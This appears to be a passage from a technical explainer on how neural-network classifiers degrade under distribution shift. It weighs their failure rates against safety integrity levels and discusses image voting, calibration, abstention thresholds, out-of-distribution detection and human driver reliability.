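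The table is only a calculation, since none of these studies had people and networks check each other's answers. It also assumes that both are equally accurate, which is rarely true in practice. The benefit requires both observers to judge every picture independently. This is realistic when a medical scan is read twice and there is time to resolve disagreements. It is much less realistic when a person supervises a network and steps in only if a case looks difficult. The cases that look difficult to the person are often not the ones the network gets wrong, so the warning is the better interpretation for that arrangement.

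## Is a gradual decline good enough where failure is dangerous?

A gradual decline is rarely enough by itself, because safety standards allow far fewer failures than most networks produce even on familiar inputs. It is most useful in a system that has to keep working in bad conditions. If the system can stop safely, a reliable warning may matter more than how gradually performance declines.

### Safety integrity levels

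A safety integrity level is a target for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, as *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains. If the function works continuously, like steering, the target is a number of failures per hour. If it works only on demand, like an emergency shutdown, the target is a probability of failure per use. These are the approximate limits that Lohn lists:

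| | Strictest level | Least strict level |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Cars | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| General industry, continuous | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| General industry, on demand | 1 in 10,000 uses | 1 in 10 uses |

The level depends on how much harm a failure could cause. For cars, engineers also consider how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. An airbag that inflates by accident falls under the strictest level, and the loss of both rear lights falls under the least strict. Lohn treats these numbers as a rough guide, since some standards don't set failure rates for software.

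Suppose an aircraft's image classifier processes ten images a second and may fail once in 1,000 hours, the least strict aviation level. Then

10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36 million images

required accuracy = 1 − 1/36,000,000 ≈ 0.99999997

Lohn argues that networks have a reliability problem before any distribution shift. In 2020, the best ImageNet classifiers were right on their first guess less than 90% of the time. Even a classifier with 99% accuracy would make 360,000 errors in those 1,000 hours, and the least strict car level is a thousand times more demanding.

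### How far does combining images help?

Lohn's arithmetic is too harsh because it counts every wrong answer as a dangerous failure. As Lohn acknowledges, engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the example of a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs at an airport. The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system is allowed to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, or 0.02%.

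If errors on different images are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of seven or more misses:

| Signs detected per image | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the system misses | 0.005% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 39% |

A network that is right only 90% of the time therefore easily meets the target. But the table also shows that a gradual decline in the network can cause a steep decline in the system. When detection per image falls from 90% to 70%, the system misses over 700 times as many signs.

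The errors are not independent, because all 12 images show the same sign in the same weather. If the network fails on every image of one sign in 1,000, perhaps because the paint has faded, the system misses at least 0.1% of signs, five times the limit, even though average accuracy per image has barely changed. Pai accepts that independence doesn't hold and uses the formula only to set requirements, which engineers must then check on realistic sequences of images.

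A very low failure rate is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier fails less than once in 36 million images, a tester would need about 108 million random images without an error. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that test images are almost never a random sample of what a system will meet, and that collecting more of them doesn't solve this. A hospital could come close to a random sample by keeping every X-ray it takes for a year, but the result would apply only to that hospital.

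### Combining exposure with a degradation curve

A degradation curve doesn't show how often each severity occurs. Lohn proposes that certifiers estimate this exposure and set it against performance at each level of shift. The overall error rate is then

total error = sum over all levels of (share of inputs × error rate)

Here are two imaginary systems, one that declines gradually and one that collapses:

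| | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 90% | 9% | 1% | |
| Gradual system | 1% | 5% | 40% | 1.75% |
| Collapsing system | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1.99% |

The gradual system's total is 0.90 + 0.45 + 0.40 points, and the collapsing system's is 0.90 + 0.09 + 1.00. On this measure the gradual system is slightly safer. (The calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker decides how often the worst inputs occur.)

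The ranking depends heavily on the exposure estimate. If severe conditions make up 5% of inputs instead of 1%, and familiar conditions shrink by the same amount, the totals become 3.31% for the gradually declining system and 5.95% for the collapsing one. If the operator can keep the system out of severe conditions, the totals become 1.36% and 1.00%, and the collapsing system is the better choice.

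The collapsing system can also be safer if people notice the collapse. A camera system that gets everything wrong in a snowstorm may produce obvious nonsense within seconds. If its operator catches 24% of the severe inputs in time and switches to a fallback that makes no errors, while nobody notices the gradual system's decline, the two systems are equally safe. If the operator catches 90%, the collapsing system's total falls to 1.09%. The gradual system makes more of its errors under mild shift, such as a light drizzle, than under severe shift, and few people would be watching for errors in mild conditions.

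However, a few seconds of total failure may be enough to cause a crash. Combining images can't help a network that is always wrong, but if the network missed the sign in 40% of images and its errors were independent, Pai's rule would still catch about 84% of the signs. A collapse is also easy to notice only if the wrong answers look wrong. So whether a gradual decline is safer than a collapse depends on whether a person or the system itself reliably detects the problem.

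### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, which engineers use as its confidence. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

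If a network gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is 0. If fog lowers its accuracy to 60% and its confidence stays at 90%, the error rises to 0.30. Ideally, its confidence would also fall to 60%, so users would know how much to rely on it.

Networks of the 2010s fell well short of this. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and found that calibration got worse along with accuracy. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on familiar data. It worked well on such data, but its calibration error rose considerably as the shift grew. An ensemble, which averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks, worked better. On distorted ImageNet photographs, the median calibration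 error was 0.102 for a standard network, 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.032 for the ensemble.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image networks with three older ones on ImageNet-C. The older networks became more overconfident as severity rose, while the newer ones were underconfident on clean photographs and their calibration error fell as the photographs got worse. This doesn't show that the newer networks can detect their own decline. Hekler and colleagues explain that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removes this accidental benefit. For one network, EVA, every correction they tried made calibration worse than no correction at severities 4 and 5.

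The most thorough evidence on real shifts, such as new scanners or locations, comes from the 420 models that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). Ensembles improved calibration here too, and networks adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so an engineer may have to choose which conditions matter more.

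Some models become less certain as images get worse, but not by enough. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the lists for three CLIP-like models grew to between 146 and 271 labels on average, a clear sign of uncertainty, but one model's lists included the right label only 53% of the time.

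In the most worrying result, a model's accuracy collapsed suddenly while its confidence fell only slightly. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two small models to choose among four names for the food in a photograph, and darkened the photographs in three steps. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was 99% accurate on the original photographs, then 99%, 92% and 22% accurate as they got darker. The last figure is about chance. Overall, the confidence it stated in words fell by only 3 points, and the average probability it gave to the words of its answer fell by 6.

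On most other kinds of damage, that second measure separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but in the dark it could not. Ferdous recommends checking the picture's quality before the model processes it, and a simple light meter would have caught this failure. The study used only 100 photographs per condition and two models of about 2 billion weights. Larger models may well give better warning.

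### Abstaining when unsure

A system can use its confidence to decide when to abstain. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile on average when p − λ(1 − p) is greater than 0, or

p > λ / (λ + 1)

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives a threshold for answering under a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If the penalty is 99 times the reward, the threshold is 99%.

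Language models already abstain in roughly this way on ordinary questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its internal confidence was 77%. By the formula, that threshold would suit a task where a wrong answer loses about 3.3 times as much as a right one gains.

But the rule depends on good calibration. If a model gives 87% confidence to every answer but is right on only 22% of them, as Qwen2-VL-2B roughly did in the dark, an 80% threshold lets every answer through. With λ = 4, the model loses an average of 2.9 points per question, whereas abstaining would lose nothing. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a similar problem in image classifiers that answer only when they are confident. Their confidence separated easy images from hard ones less well as the shift grew.

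*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) compared ten models with human judgements of when to abstain. Each question came with a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. When they replaced all three, human annotators judged that abstaining was right in about 98% of cases. The models abstained far too rarely, and their confidence stayed between about 60% and 100%.

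With two of the three replaced, the models abstained more often than the annotators thought right. That is harder to call a fault, since most of the evidence was misleading. Reasoning step by step didn't always help. It raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy on unaltered questions from 90% to 96%, but when everything had been replaced, it lowered the model's rate of correct answers from 81% to 51%.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

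Another approach is to detect out-of-distribution inputs and raise an alarm. Many detectors use a classifier's own features or confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors make errors no refinement can remove. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what distinguishes cats from dogs. If a picture of an airplane has a feature that usually indicates a dog, the classifier may confidently label it a dog.

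In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance gave a random dog a higher "unfamiliar" score than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Larger models, more data and ensembles did not solve the underlying problem.

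Confidence-based detectors also raise false alarms, because a blurry but familiar picture can make a network uncertain. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect errors, since a classifier can do well on images that are far from the familiar ones, as Guan and Zhou found in their hospital study.

### When there is no safe way to stop

An alarm is useful only if the system can switch to a safer action. Lohn objects that many systems can't, such as a car without a steering wheel. A military system that has lost contact with its base can't receive instructions, and a cyber defence system may have to act faster than any person could. People can take over less often as systems become more automated.

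Some systems have a partial fallback. If fog makes a car's camera unreliable, the car can rely more on radar, provided the fog doesn't affect both. Engineers can also restrict where a system operates, for example by keeping driverless cars in dry, sunny places. These measures reduce exposure to the worst conditions but rarely eliminate it.

Somebody has to estimate how well the system performs on the remaining inputs when it can't stop. A gradual decline is most valuable here, because a network that is right 60% of the time in a snowstorm still gives the rest of the system usable information that a collapsed network would not.

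### How reliable are people?

People who can't see well can often slow down, look again or ask for help, which makes them much safer than their performance on brief images would suggest. Ollikka and colleagues' participants often misjudged rotated objects after seeing them for 40 milliseconds, but drivers don't rely on a single glimpse that short.

*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, reports 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3 million hours of driving. Under the strictest car standard, a function may fail once in 100 million hours, so human driving kills people about 33 times as often as a single function may fail. Drivers must make dangerous mistakes far more often than that, since most such mistakes kill nobody.

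Human driving therefore wouldn't meet the strictest level either, which is one reason to use people as the standard instead. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) calls this approach promising for many learning systems. Proposed targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer.

The blog post *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) gives a much higher estimate of human reliability. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and there is about one death per 100 million miles, only one decision in 10 billion is fatal. The post compares this with the accuracy of good deep learning models and concludes that people are several orders of magnitude more reliable. It makes similar estimates for surgery and for flying, where about 40 million commercial flights a year had only a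 handful of fatal crashes.

Several replies to *Humans are very reliable agents* point out that the comparison sets the death rate of a whole driving system against the accuracy of one component, a classifier. Drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, and they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. Road design, vehicle safety features and training also keep many mistakes from becoming fatal. A fair comparison would use deaths per mile for both human-driven and self-driving cars on similar roads.

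People don't always judge their own certainty better than models do. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading language models how sure they were of their answers to 200 questions, and two of them did better than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This small test of knowledge doesn't show how well models or people recognise when fog has made them unreliable.

One advantage of human drivers is their variety, which makes them unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day. Lohn notes that this variety protects against fleet-wide failures but makes it impractical to test every operator in depth. Copies of a single network are easier to test, but if one copy misreads a certain sign in wet snow, the others are likely to misread it too.
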